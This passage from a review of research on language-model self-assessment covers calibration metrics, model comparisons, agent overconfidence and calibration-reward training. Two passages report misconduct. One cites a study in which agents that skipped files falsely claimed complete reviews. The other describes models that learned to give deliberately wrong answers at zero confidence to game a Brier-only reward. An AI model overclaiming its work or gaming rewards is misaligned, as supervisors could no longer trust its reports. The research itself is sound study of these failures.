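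This score still depends on type-1 skill. The theory assumes that each case gives the observer some amount of evidence. The answer depends on which side of a boundary the evidence falls, and confidence depends on how far it is from the boundary. When a skilled observer is wrong, the evidence is usually close to the boundary, so confidence is low. Its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than a weaker observer's does, even if both make full use of their evidence.

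*Meta-d′* is meant to correct for this. It is the type-1 $d'$ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the confidence pattern that the researcher actually saw. Dividing it by the real $d'$ gives the *M-ratio*:

$$M=\frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

According to *Rescaling confidence* (2026), an M-ratio of 1 means confidence captures all the information behind the answers, and a meta-d′ of 0 means confidence carries no information about correctness.

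In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026), gpt-4.1-nano read invented patient histories and decided whether each pointed to Alzheimer-type decline or to cognitive problems caused by depression. It recognized about 86% of the Alzheimer-type cases and mistook about 1% of the depression cases for Alzheimer-type decline, for a $d'$ of 3.46. Its AUROC of 0.88 looks good, but its meta-d′ was only 1.07, giving an M-ratio of about 0.31. An observer this good at the diagnosis should have been much better at spotting its own errors. Nazzal treats the ratio as exploratory because the model made only seven errors.

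The correction has limits of its own. Meta-d′ requires a task with two alternatives, which rules out most of what people ask language models to do. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) argues for using it where possible, but acknowledges that recent work has challenged the belief that the M-ratio is independent of task skill. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, shows that on open-ended questions the M-ratio comes out near 1 by construction, because $d'$ and meta-d′ are then computed from the same table of confidence against correctness. Cacioli uses a measure from information theory instead:

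$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

The denominator is how uncertain an observer who hasn't seen the confidence score would be about whether an answer is right, and the numerator is how much the score reduces that uncertainty. The ratio is 0 if the score is uninformative.

### Mixed results on model size

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) is the widest test of the effect of size within model families. It put 524 questions to 20 models and, after most answers, asked the model to keep or withdraw its answer. The main score is the percentage of wrong answers withdrawn minus the percentage of right answers withdrawn. A model that withdraws 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones scores 30 points, and one that keeps every answer scores 0.

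Cacioli reported how model size affected results on the 90 questions designed to test calibration. The table adds each model's average over all five groups of questions that used this method.

| Family, smallest model first | Calibration questions | Average of five groups |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen (80B Instruct, 235B, Coder 480B) | 30.1, 21.8, 11.2 | 29.5, 23.1, 31.2 |
| GPT-5.4 (nano, mini, full) | 17.1, 22.4, 27.7 | 5.1, 23.0, 27.9 |
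| Gemma (1B, 12B, 27B) | 18.3, 18.3, 16.7 | not listed, 21.0, 10.9 |

On the calibration questions, scores fell with size for Qwen, rose for GPT-5.4 and stayed flat for Gemma. The Qwen result is weak evidence that greater size lowers scores, because the largest Qwen model is a coding specialist and so differs in training as well as size. It also has the highest average of the three Qwen models over the five groups. GPT-5.4's scores rose with size in both columns. Each model answered each question only once, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

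In Cacioli's results, accuracy and the withdrawal score were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.16. Cacioli described the rankings for accuracy and self-monitoring as largely inverted, but that would produce a strongly negative correlation. The description does fit some models. With one outlier excluded, GLM-5 ranked first for accuracy and ninth for self-monitoring, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked thirteenth for accuracy and second for self-monitoring.

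Cacioli had cited *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* as independent support, because an early version found that ranking four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters by accuracy exactly reversed their ranking by how informative their confidence was. Cacioli withdrew that finding in July 2026. The automatic marking had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because it often failed to recognize a right answer inside a longer sentence. With corrected marks, the rank correlation between accuracy and the informativeness of confidence was −0.80 on TriviaQA, which is weak evidence with only four models, and 0 on a second question set.

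A more practical result still held after the correction. When each of the four models answered only the half of the questions on which it was most confident, accuracy rose by 26 points for Llama-3-8B-Base, whose confidence was the most informative. It rose by 17 points for Gemma-2-9B, whose confidence was the least informative, though that model was the most accurate of the four when they answered every question.

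A third dataset covers more models. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked 33 models to answer 1,500 multiple-choice questions from the academic test MMLU and to state their confidence from 0 to 100. AUROC ranged from 0.50 for Gemma 3 1B to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6. Size helped a little in some families. GPT-5.4 nano scored 0.58, while the mini and full versions both scored 0.65. The open models GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B scored 0.79 and 0.80, well above all three. An earlier version reported 0.53 for GPT-oss-120B because the software recorded a confidence of 50 whenever it could not read one, which happened on 980 of the 1,500 questions.

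Newer models often did better than their predecessors. Between Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, for example, AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.77. To find out why, Cacioli looked at the questions that Gemma 3 had got wrong with at least 70% confidence. Gemma 4 answered 83% of them correctly, but on the ones it still got wrong, its confidence was barely lower than Gemma 3's. It also gave wrong answers to 32 questions that Gemma 3 had got right, at an average confidence of 91%. AUROC went up mostly because confident errors disappeared, which is the same illusion as in the ten-question example.

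Claude Opus shows something closer to real improvement. AUROC rose from 0.71 for Opus 4.1 to 0.80 for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 corrected 35% of Opus 4.1's confident errors. Average confidence fell from 89% to 81% on the questions it still got wrong, and by about as much, from 86% to 78%, on the ones it corrected. This suggests that Opus 4.5 was better at recognizing difficult questions, but doesn't show whether it could tell which of its answers to them were correct. AUROC then stayed flat through Opus 4.6 and 4.7, although accuracy kept rising.

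These scores also depend on how the researcher asks. Twenty models took both of Cacioli's tests, and their scores on the two were uncorrelated. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept nearly every answer in the battery, right or wrong, yet its stated confidence on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.77. Gemma 3 12B withdrew answers selectively in the battery, but its stated confidence on MMLU was at chance. An AUROC for stated percentages therefore can't support a safety case for a system that acts on keep-or-withdraw decisions, or vice versa.

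Nazzal ran the medical test on five GPT models, with 108 scorable answers from each. GPT-5 had the highest AUROC, 0.92, but the older and much smaller gpt-4.1-nano came next with 0.87. The larger gpt-4.1-mini answered more accurately than gpt-4.1-nano but had an AUROC of only 0.79, and gpt-5-nano had 0.64. This ranking is not very reliable, since gpt-4.1-mini's AUROC is based on about four errors. GPT-5.5 made no errors, so it had no AUROC. As models improve, developers will need harder tests to measure this ability, because a test on which a model makes no mistakes can't show whether it would notice one.

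Against these mixed results, *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Yale and the University of California, Irvine, found that existing work generally links larger size to better self-assessment. Liu and colleagues caution that this link rests on few data points, all from either models with fewer than 9 billion parameters or commercial models of undisclosed size, and that the tasks differ between studies. The survey also describes work on digit manipulation in which the smallest reasoning models in some families assessed themselves more accurately than larger models in the same family. A developer therefore has little basis for predicting that a bigger model will assess itself better, though there is reasonable evidence of improvement between particular versions in particular families.

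### Coding tasks and paid contracts

All of these tests ask about answers to short questions, usually after the model has given them. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested predictions made in advance. They showed Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 Python programming tasks and asked them to estimate their chance of solving each in one attempt, warning that failure would have serious consequences. In a separate run, the models tried to solve the tasks. The newest models were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Barkan and colleagues switched off extended reasoning so that models could not solve a task in their reasoning before predicting the result.

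Every model overestimated its success rate, but most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. Barkan and colleagues ordered the models in each family by general capability and found no trend in the Llama or GPT families. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell with each step up in capability and AUROC tended to rise, but most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models.

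In the second experiment, a model's predictions affected its earnings. The model was offered nine contracts in a row, each for one programming task, and could accept or decline each one. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one lost $1. The model saw the result of every contract it accepted before the next offer. Barkan and colleagues built the contracts from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. They used all 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks over nine contracts. Across these sequences, half the tasks were solvable, so a model that accepted everything would break even, while one with perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

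GPT 4.1 barely changed its behavior and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline more often, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half, the ideal rate. Its profits rose, but its AUROC did not. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also earned much more with experience, while their AUROC improved only slightly.

More caution can raise profits without improving discrimination. Suppose that one threshold on a model's confidence scores would let it accept 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the unsolvable ones. The model earns nothing if it sets the threshold so low that it accepts every task. With the higher threshold, it earns $0.5\times0.7-0.5\times0.3=0.20$ dollars per contract from the same scores. The Sonnet models became more selective with experience, and they could already rank the tasks to some degree.

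No model became fully calibrated. Even after failing half the time, all of them still predicted success on more than half the tasks. Their choices closely followed their stated confidence, and Barkan and colleagues found that the decisions were roughly rational given those estimates. This is partly encouraging for a safety case, because it suggests that a model's stated confidence is connected to what it does. However, the tasks were easier to sort than real work would be, because the selection left out every task that some of the models could solve and others could not.

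In the third experiment, five OpenAI models and five Claude models worked on 499 real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Each model could run up to 70 commands per problem and had to estimate its chance of success after each command. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT 4o became substantially less so, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each problem. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose in the early steps and then fell below where it began. Their confidence first rose quickly on the problems they went on to solve, and later rose gradually on the others too. Only four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUROC after finishing than at the first step. Reasoning models did no better than non-reasoning models.

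### Rescaling repairs calibration and leaves discrimination as it was

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on harder work, using 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro that require changes to about four files on average. One agent did each task, and another built on the same model estimated the chance that the work would pass its tests. The second agent made its estimate before the work began, after reviewing the finished code, or after reviewing it with instructions to look for bugs. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, where Kaddour and colleagues gave them.

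| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after bug hunt | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC after ordinary review | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
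| AUROC after bug hunt | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

Every model is clearly and substantially overconfident. Discrimination is poor, but it is unclear how poor. Gemini succeeded on only 22 tasks, and so few successes make the intervals wide. Only one of the seven AUROC intervals lies entirely above 0.5, the level of chance, and it starts at 0.51. All three models had a slightly higher AUROC before the work than after an ordinary review of it, even though the reviewing agent had more information. None of these differences is statistically significant on its own. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewer and distracts it from how hard the task is.

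The instruction to look for bugs lowered all three models' predictions of success. To see whether it also made the predictions more informative, Kaddour and colleagues compared the drops on successful and failed tasks. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, so the instruction made it more pessimistic regardless of the outcome. Claude's fell by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, and Gemini's by 5 and 18, as expected if the instruction improved their judgment. With 100 tasks, even these larger gaps could be due to chance.

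If GPT's estimates only need lowering, nobody has to pay for a bug hunt. Kaddour and colleagues instead applied *Platt scaling*, a standard form of recalibration. It passes each confidence score $s$ through an S-shaped curve,

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

and chooses $a$ and $b$ to fit known outcomes. They measured the result by *expected calibration error*, which sorts predictions into bands of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual success in each band, and averages the gaps. The error was 0.42 for GPT's ordinary reviews and 0.30 after the bug hunt. Platt scaling of the ordinary reviews cut it to 0.01.

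GPT's AUROC was still 0.58 despite this apparently near-complete fix, because a positive $a$ leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

Kaddour and colleagues don't state which tasks they used to fit the curve. If they fitted and tested it on the same 100 tasks, average confidence would match the success rate automatically. On a separate set of 100 tasks, chance alone would typically move the success rate about 4 points from 35%, so an error as low as 0.01 would be surprising. The reported error probably shows how well the curve fits the results used to create it. A safety case would need the error on tasks not used for fitting.

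Discrimination matters a lot when someone has to decide which work to accept unchecked. Suppose that 35% of an agent's attempts succeed, and that its scores for successes and for failures form two bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.58, only about 44% of the top-scoring fifth of attempts would succeed, compared with about 81% with an AUROC of 0.85. In the first case, perfect recalibration would correct the agent's confidence in those attempts to 44%, so a sensible developer would still check them. But recalibration would not give the developer a group of attempts that was safe to leave unchecked.

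Discrimination can improve while calibration gets worse. When Kaddour and colleagues took the higher of GPT's estimates from before and after the work, AUROC rose to 0.68, the best for any method they tried, but calibration error rose to 0.44. Taking the lower estimate cut the error to 0.32 and left AUROC at 0.57. A developer with enough checked results could reasonably prefer the higher estimate, because rescaling it can correct the calibration error.

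Asking several models did not solve the problem either. Before the work began, all three models agreed on whether the attempt would succeed for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Combining predictions helps only if the models make different mistakes, and these models were all too optimistic.

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates at three points during the work. Confidence generally fell, whereas Barkan and colleagues had seen it rise in the Sonnet models. The two studies used different models, tasks and procedures. Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent watch the work and told it to consider signs of confusion. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, so it went from overestimating the true success rate of 27% to underestimating it. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.62 to 0.52. Confidence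 dropped almost equally for attempts that succeeded and attempts that failed, so a rule that stopped the agent when confidence fell would have stopped many attempts that were going to succeed.

### Agents in the second half of 2026

In October 2026, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary repeated the advance-prediction test in *Blind Spots*, using tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a terminal. They compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models, with two 9-billion-parameter models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B. On a set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of 89 tasks, the overestimates grew to 15, 24 and 41 points.

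Much of GLM-5.2's advantage in predicting its own success comes from being better at the tasks. The three models succeeded on about 73%, 55% and 42% of attempts on the first set. Adding the gaps back gives predictions of roughly 86%, 77% and 80%. These predictions were similar, and the strongest model's happened to be closest to its actual success rate. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both gave themselves an 88% chance of success, but in 32 attempts each, GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B never did.

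Suvarna and colleagues also reported *Brier scores*, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, for which lower is better. GLM-5.2 scored 0.21, and the small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40. But a forecaster who predicted GLM-5.2's average success rate, 73%, for every task would have scored about 0.20, slightly better than the model's own task-by-task predictions.

Another experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that stronger models judge work better, because it removes the difference in accuracy by having all three models judge the same attempts. For each task, the models were given 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B and picked the one most likely to have succeeded. A random pick would have been right 42% of the time, and a perfect judge 85%. Qwen3.5-9B scored 54%, Tmax-9B 55% and GLM-5.2 65%. GLM-5.2 also beat the small models when the attempts were its own or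 Tmax-9B's. The experiment measures skill at checking finished work, which could support an estimator outside the model. GLM-5.2 had this skill even though it could not predict its own results with any precision.

Another October 2026 paper, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, compared the scores agents expected with the scores they got. Agents were overconfident on average. The smallest model was the most overconfident, but the medium and large ones were about equal, so the gain from size seems to level off here. The amount of reasoning made virtually no difference. Giving agents more information about the task helped, especially at the level the paper calls "protocol", and a developer can do this without waiting for a new model. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 models on reasoning questions and found that overconfidence was greatest on hard tasks and turned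 into underconfidence on the easiest. If that holds for agents, a developer who gives a more capable model harder work may bring back the overconfidence that the added capability had removed.

AUROC is harder to interpret for agents, because an agent can score well for reasons that have little to do with foresight. Hathidara (2026) points out in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* that a confidence score recorded at every step can rank successes above failures because some tasks are easier, the attempt is going well, or the episode is near its end. Hathidara tested a Qwen2.5-7B agent in three simulated settings, including household chores and online shopping. Before any special training, the agent's stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.58. A formula that used only the step number and the agent's output length reached 0.79 to 0.86.

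Barkan and colleagues compared estimates at the same step, but each model tried each software problem only once. Their AUROC therefore can't distinguish a model's sense of which problems are hard from its sense that the current attempt is failing. Separating the two requires comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task, at the same step. A safety case may need either ability. A system that recognizes hard tasks can send them to a person before it starts, but to stop a bad attempt halfway, it has to notice that the attempt has gone wrong.

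An agent's final report can also overstate its success. For *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, the Tara Research Team asked eight commercial and four open models to review sets of files. In 68% of runs, the agent did not read every file, and in 80% of those incomplete runs, its final report either falsely claimed a complete review or failed to mention the gap. That rate ranged from 59% to 96% across models. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read everything. These failures may not come from poor self-knowledge, but they still affect what a supervisor can infer from a confident report.

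## Training a model to state its confidence correctly

Most of the models described so far were overconfident, partly because of ordinary training. Developers usually train reasoning models on questions with checkable answers, where a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. Under this rule, a guess never scores lower than declining to answer, and the model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward. Researchers have therefore tried making the reward depend on stated confidence too. Their results are the most direct evidence on whether training can improve self-knowledge, although they come from fairly small models.

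### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards bluffing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives no marks for a blank answer. A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. So if two models know the same things, the one that guesses when unsure will outscore the one that answers "I don't know", however small $p$ is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers use such scores to choose data and training methods, so the incentive to guess can shape a model even if the benchmark isn't used in its training.

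Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Answering then earns, on average,

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p>t$. This is Chow's rule worked backwards: the examiner picks the threshold and sets the penalty to match. A 75% threshold, for example, needs a penalty of 3 (the paper misprints this as 2). A model with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.6 points on average by answering, and one with a 90% chance gains 0.6.

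Telling a model the scoring rule doesn't make it good at following it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark and told them how much credit they would get for declining. The models declined more often as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored lower than a system that declined every question, which means that more than a quarter of the answers they gave were wrong at the 75% threshold and more than a tenth at the 90% threshold.

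The same experiment shows how judging a model only by accuracy can lead developers to reject a useful fix. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and decline if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy. Once the prompt stated the scoring rule, a version of the same method improved the score at every penalty they tried.

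Overconfidence seems to arise mainly after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretrained models are often well calibrated, because badly scaled probabilities make their predictions worse. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues prove that calibrated pretrained models must make some errors, but OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that a model can still avoid false answers by abstaining.

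### Adding confidence to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence $q$ with each answer. They subtracted the squared gap between this confidence and the outcome from the usual reward. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=z-(q-z)^2$$

The subtracted term is the Brier score, which is a *proper scoring rule*: a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probability. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

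$$p-\left[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\right]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

Suppose a model's answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model reports 0.7, it scores 0.91 when right and -0.49 when wrong, for an average of 0.49. If it reports 1.0, it scores 1 when right and -1 when wrong, for an average of 0.40. The plain correctness reward averages 0.7 in both cases, so it creates no incentive for the honest report.

An honest model earns $p^2$ on average, which rises with $p$, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. This incentive requires the correctness term. With the Brier score alone, an honest answer at 70% confidence loses 0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence loses nothing.

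Models do learn this trick. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small models with a range of rewards in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. When the Brier score was the only reward, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B, which has 3 billion parameters, fell to almost zero on all four datasets.

Doubling the normal weight of the Brier term rewards the model for giving up on hard questions, because an honest answer earns $2p^2-p$ on average, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 50%. On one dataset, accuracy with the doubled weight was 53% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% under the plain correctness reward. At the normal weight, accuracy was about the same as under the plain correctness reward.

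Tan and colleagues also connect proper scoring rules with the exam that states a threshold. Reporting a confidence of $q$ is like taking the exam at every threshold at once and answering only where the threshold is below $q$. If the exam at threshold $t$ has a weight of $2(1-t)$, the total scores for a right and a wrong answer are

$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt=1-(1-q)^2,\qquad -\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt=-q^2$$

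These are the two values of the reward that Damani and colleagues used. With any other positive weights, a model would still earn the most reward on average by stating its true confidence, so a developer could give the most weight to thresholds near the one its system will use.

A developer can also choose a reward that penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. Under one such reward, a wrong answer at 99% confidence loses about 3.6 points, compared with 0.98 under the Brier-based reward. Tan and colleagues found that rewards of this kind generally produced less overconfident models. But training with this one reduced accuracy on the easier problems of a difficult math set to 33%, compared with 53% when training rewarded only correctness.

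### What the calibration reward achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from different paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed, so the model often lacked the evidence to answer. They tested it on HotpotQA and on six datasets it wasn't trained on, which cover trivia, math, science and common-sense questions. The table compares the trained model with the original model, with a model trained on correctness alone, and with the correctness-only model paired with a separate classifier trained to predict its errors. Calibration error in the table is the expected calibration error described earlier.

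| | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Unfamiliar: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 54% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward and classifier | 63% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 54% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Calibration reward | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The calibration reward hardly reduced accuracy. On the unfamiliar datasets, the model's AUROC barely fell, but its calibration error was seven times as high as on HotpotQA. Recalibration can correct calibration error but not a drop in AUROC, so this result is better for a developer than the reverse. The classifier did nearly as well as the model on HotpotQA but was much worse at finding errors on the unfamiliar datasets.

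The results were less encouraging in a second experiment that used math problems as training data. The model trained with the calibration reward had an AUROC of 0.67 on math and 0.60 on unfamiliar datasets. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.78 on math but only 0.55 on the unfamiliar datasets. An outside estimator like this classifier may therefore be better for a system that handles a narrow and stable range of questions.

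The model trained with the calibration reward also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. To test how much this helped, Damani and colleagues told it to skip the analysis, and its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When they asked the correctness-trained model to write the same kind of analysis, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward, and a developer couldn't get it by changing the prompt.

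The model's confidence was still somewhat inconsistent. When a model gives different answers to the same question, at most one can be right, so its confidence in them should add up to no more than 100%. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded it on unfamiliar datasets, so the model was sometimes too confident in contradictory answers.

### Asking the model whether it knows

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* describes a method called ESMA (Evolution Strategy for Metacognitive Alignment), which trains yes-or-no judgments instead of percentages. The model answers a factual question in one conversation. In a separate conversation it sees the same question and says whether it knows the answer, without seeing what it answered. The reward depends on both replies:

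| | Says it knows | Says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| **Factual answer right** | 2 | 1 |
| **Factual answer wrong** | 0 | 1 |

If the model has a probability $p$ of answering correctly, claiming to know earns $2p$ on average and claiming not to know earns 1, so the model should claim to know only when $p$ is above 50%. It gains nothing by answering wrongly on purpose. When the researchers rewarded only the match between the two replies, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to every factual question.

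Standard training methods adjust a model using one conversation at a time, which makes it hard to reward a relationship between two conversations. ESMA instead makes many copies of the model with small random changes to their weights, scores each copy on pairs of questions, shifts the original toward the changes that scored well, and repeats the process. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, this raised type-2 $d'$, which measures how well the model's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, from 0.20 to 0.93. Two common reinforcement learning methods reached 0.31 and 0.70.

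Before ESMA, five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters had type-2 $d'$ scores between 0.04 and 0.64. After it, they scored between 0.89 and 1.02. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.94 and 0.95 on the same test without ESMA, although they answered far more questions correctly. Type-2 $d'$ depends partly on skill at the questions, and ESMA also raised some models' accuracy, for instance from 36% to 51% for Qwen2.5 3B. But the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by one percentage point, so better answers can't explain its higher type-2 $d'$.

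The researchers also tried an existing method that trains only for calibration. It reduced the smallest model's calibration error from 80% to 8% but raised type-2 $d'$ only to 0.43. A developer who reported only the calibration error would greatly overstate how much the model had improved at finding its mistakes.

A model trained this way might just say yes whenever the subject of a question sounds familiar. To test this, the researchers taught the smallest model half of a set of questions and answers about invented events, then trained it with ESMA on ordinary trivia. Type-2 $d'$ on the invented events rose from 0.20 to 0.65, although the model had never practised judging its knowledge of them, so the skill carried over to newly learned facts. The result doesn't fully rule out familiarity, because the model had seen the wording of the questions it was taught and may have recognized them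 without checking whether it knew the answer. This matters for a prescription assistant, which will meet cases described in words it hasn't seen before.

Another possibility is that the model picked up patterns specific to English. Without further training, the same model's type-2 $d'$ rose from 0.08 to 0.29 in Chinese, from 0.27 to 0.42 in Korean and from 0.49 to 0.63 in Spanish. These gains are much smaller than the 0.73 gain in English and hard to interpret, because the model answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly in each language. Transfer to grade-school science questions that require reasoning was also limited. Type-2 $d'$ improved in all three Qwen models tested but reached only 0.22 to 0.53.

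### Whether 0.75 is a ceiling

The AUROC of the Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters rose from between 0.60 and 0.68 to about 0.75. Two models with 14 billion parameters reached 0.74 and 0.77. These values match the type-2 $d'$ results, because a $d'$ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76 if confidence in right and wrong answers forms two bell curves of equal width.

Model size is unlikely to be limiting these scores, since a ninefold increase in parameters made almost no difference. Other models have also done better on the same kind of trivia. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) used several calibration rewards to train models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on math problems, then tested them on TriviaQA. AUROC ranged from 0.79 to 0.87 when the models rated their answers after giving them. The comparison is imperfect because the 7-billion-parameter model already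 scored 0.76 before calibration training.

A more likely explanation is that ESMA requires a harder judgment. Its models must report whether they know something without seeing the answer they gave, whereas the models in the CALIBER experiments could see a finished answer. One design in those experiments elicited confidence before any reasoning, and its AUROC on TriviaQA was only 0.61 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger.

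Training also cannot make advance predictions perfect if a model's answers vary randomly. Suppose a model's chances of success on different questions are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and it knows each chance exactly. It will still fail some questions that it had a 90% chance of getting right and succeed on some where it had a 10% chance, so its AUROC will be 0.83. A model that rates its answer afterwards can do better because it knows which answer it gave.

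The training method may also contribute. ESMA's reward depends only on whether the chance of success is above or below 50%, so it doesn't directly train the model to rank a question it has a 95% chance of answering correctly above one where the chance is 60%. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train one model to judge the same questions both before and after answering. For now, 0.75 is best treated as this method's result on advance judgments about trivia, and it is weak evidence of any limit on models. A safety case needs evidence about advance judgments if the system decides whether to start a task, but it can use the higher figures for judgments made after answering if the system decides whether to release a finished answer.

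### Questions unlike the training data

Finlay and colleagues designed CALIBER to train both kinds of judgment. The model states its confidence before reasoning and again after answering. Training compares the first estimate with how often the model succeeded over several attempts at the question, and the second with whether this particular answer was right. The table shows how the second estimate performed on new math problems and on three unfamiliar datasets, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

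| Dataset | 7B: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | 30B: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math (familiar) | 78% | 0.03 | 0.81 | 82% | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| TriviaQA | 63% | 0.08 | 0.81 | 57% | 0.11 | 0.86 |
| GPQA | 38% | 0.09 | 0.59 | 58% | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 0.30 | 0.67 | 5% | 0.40 | 0.67 |

Both models stayed fairly well calibrated on TriviaQA and GPQA but were poorly calibrated on SimpleQA, where they got only one question in twenty right. The larger model's calibration error there was 0.40, which implies an average confidence of about 45% if it was overconfident at every level. A safety case that relied on the calibration error measured on math would badly underestimate the risk on questions like these.

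The effect on discrimination depended on the model. On GPQA, calibration training raised the larger model's AUROC from 0.63 to 0.73, but the smaller model's stayed at about 0.58 even though its calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.09. The design that asked for confidence only before reasoning produced a model like the invented Model A, which gives every answer the same confidence. On math, the larger model trained this way had a calibration error of only 0.02 but an AUROC of 0.51.

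Finlay and colleagues tested their idea of matching each judgment to its own target by swapping the two targets. Calibration error rose for both models on all three unfamiliar datasets, including from 0.03 to 0.14 for the larger model on GPQA. AUROC changed much less, and in two of the six comparisons it was higher with the swapped targets. Matching the targets therefore seems to help mainly with the scale of the confidence scores.

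In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) added a different second judgment, the model's confidence in its reasoning. When an answer is right, their reward penalizes any gap between confidence in the reasoning and confidence in the answer. When the answer is wrong, the reward also penalizes confidence in the reasoning. They trained three models on math and tested them on six unfamiliar datasets, alongside models trained with the reward from Damani and colleagues.

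| | Original model: AUROC | Damani reward: calibration error | AUROC | RL-ARC: calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
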